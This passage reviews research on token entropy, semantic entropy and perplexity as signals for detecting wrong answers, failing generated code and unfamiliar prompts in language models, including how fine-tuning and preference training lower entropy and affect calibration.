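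Farquhar and colleagues used the score to predict wrong answers, so AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrong answers from correct ones. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy that ignores meaning.

Like a maximum entropy distribution, semantic entropy depends on how one divides the outcomes. Asked when a television service had launched, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as an error.

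The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and the AUROC was only 58%. The temperature was 0.7, which may have made the problem worse, since *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1.

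### Token entropy in correct and incorrect answers

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested whether the whole distribution of token entropies differs between correct and incorrect answers. They collected 500 answers from each of ten models on each of eight question sets and used another language model to label the errors. For each of the 80 combinations of model and question set, they compared the pooled token entropies of correct answers with those of incorrect answers using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

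The difference between correct and incorrect answers was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 cases. After Villani and colleagues removed the difference in averages, it was significant in all 80, so the distributions also differ in shape. But the median gap was only 0.10, which means that in a typical case the share of tokens below any threshold differs by at most 10 percentage points between correct and incorrect answers. With thousands of tokens, a test can detect a gap that is too small to sort individual answers reliably. The test also treats tokens as independent, which Villani and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

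Their own score, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), combines an answer's average token entropy $\bar h$ with its maximum $h_{\max}$:

$$\sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $F_0(z)$ is the share of reference-set tokens with entropy at most $z$. The maximum keeps a single uncertain step, such as the date in the earlier example, from disappearing in the average. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the models, averaged over the eight question sets. CES uses an unlabeled reference set.

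| Score | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| CES | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 65.5 | 62.4 |

CES improves on the simple average by about half a point. Semantic entropy, which needs several samples per question, does worse than both on these two models, the reverse of the 2024 result. Villani and colleagues used different models and mostly short answers, where wording varies less, so grouping by meaning has less variation to remove.

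Average token entropy can rank answers backwards, giving hallucinated answers lower scores than correct ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested Llama-2-13B-Chat on four tasks. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 51%, 55%, 59% and 26%, where 50% is chance, and semantic entropy stayed between 48% and 59%. On the task where average entropy scored 26%, counting the tokens in the answer scored 87%. A plausible reason is that longer answers have more room for errors but a lower average entropy, because token entropy tends to fall as a text goes on (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*).

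### Passing and failing code

Computer code allows a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One task required comparing every pair of elements in a list. A correct program did so, while another compared only neighbours and failed. The two programs had similar average token probabilities, because each line of the faulty one was ordinary code.

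The table gives the AUROC of average token entropy for detecting failing programs, in percent, on two sets of short programming tasks:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.5 | 56.7 |
| OpenCoder | 63.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The entropy distributions for passing and failing programs overlapped heavily. None of the 17 scores computed from generated code, several of which compare repeated samples, reached 70%. Six scores computed from the prompt alone did no better overall.

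Rathnasuriya and Yang also kept only the programs with the lowest entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, keeping the lowest-entropy quarter raised the pass rate from 65.9% to 79.0%. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, none of the lowest-entropy tenth of programs from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. A random tenth would have contained about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder.

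### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

All these tests concern errors rather than unfamiliar prompts. A model can fail at a familiar kind of programming task, and it can correctly summarize an article from a newspaper it never saw in training. Refusals show the difference most clearly. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to decline unanswerable questions produce "I don't know" with low entropy, as they do when stating a fact confidently. An entropy test would therefore not flag the reply, which is correct for detecting errors but a failure for detecting unfamiliar prompts.

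In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well unfamiliar prompts can be detected. They gave four other kinds of text to PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on BBC articles. The table gives AUROC in percent for three scores. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens the model wrote. AP-OOD compares the network's internal vectors for the prompt's tokens with those for training articles, and learns which tokens to emphasize instead of averaging them all.

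| Unfamiliar text | Output entropy | Output perplexity | AP-OOD, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 59.8 | 41.7 | 97.5 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 76.9 | 52.9 | 98.5 |
| Reddit posts | 93.4 | 82.6 | 99.9 |
| Casual dialogues | 87.1 | 77.9 | 99.8 |
| Mean | 79.3 | 63.8 | 98.9 |

Entropy detects Reddit posts well but does little better than guessing on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. As with images, it works better on inputs that differ greatly from the training data than on similar ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention an earlier finding that may help explain the poor results on news articles. Models trained on BBC articles often summarize CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that probably has low entropy after its first few words.

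They attribute entropy's weakness in summarization to the many valid summaries of any article, which raise entropy for familiar prompts too. Translation restricts the wording more, and the gap between entropy and AP-OOD was smaller there. For an English-to-French model tested on eight kinds of text, entropy averaged 69.1% and the best version of AP-OOD averaged 77.4%. Entropy scored highest of all the methods on passages from the Koran, at 86.0%, but did no better than guessing on medical texts.

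Both models had learned one task from a known collection of texts. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a general-purpose model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that training on text from across the web blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work, partly because the models' training data are often secret.

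The perplexity of the prompt itself is a partial substitute. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that it correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data. Perplexity is better suited than entropy to detecting unfamiliar inputs because it depends on the words that actually appear. If a model gives the next word a 99% chance of being "Paris" and the prompt continues with "cheese", the entropy at that step is low, but the unlikely word raises the perplexity.

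Output entropy responds to strange context, at least briefly. Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let the model continue. Entropy jumped at that point, then fell as the model added more of its own text. Averaging entropy over a long answer would therefore dilute the signal.

### Training after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and often train it further to produce answers that people prefer or that earn a reward. Yang and colleagues measured how this later training affects entropy by using the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average token entropy. The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy.

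This further training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in entropy from 2.5 nats to 0.2. In one set of models that wrote stories, fine-tuning on examples lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on preferences lowered it further to 2.17. Which stage had the larger effect varied between models. In the OLMo-2 family, it was fine-tuning on examples in the model with 7 billion parameters and preference training in the one with 13 billion.

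The training objective helps explain why entropy falls. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model that samples 60/40 averages 0.52, while one that always gives the likelier answer averages 0.6. The reward therefore favours zero entropy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also lists right-or-wrong rewards among the causes of poor calibration.

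In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations to test calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer matches how often it is right. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training. Their theory predicts calibration only for questions like those in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar prompts.

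Lower entropy does not by itself make errors harder to distinguish from correct outputs. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two code models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In OpenCoder, the average entropy of failing programs fell from 0.48 to 0.24, but that of passing programs changed by a similar amount, and the AUROC stayed near 50%. In DeepSeek-Coder, the entropy of failing programs also fell, yet the AUROC rose from 44% to 57%.

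Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a report of expected progress, a report of an event that ruined the plan, or random noise. Entropy was higher after the ruined plan or the noise than after expected progress, but the difference was smaller in models with heavier preference and instruction training. Entropy was therefore a weaker sign of unfamiliar context in those models.
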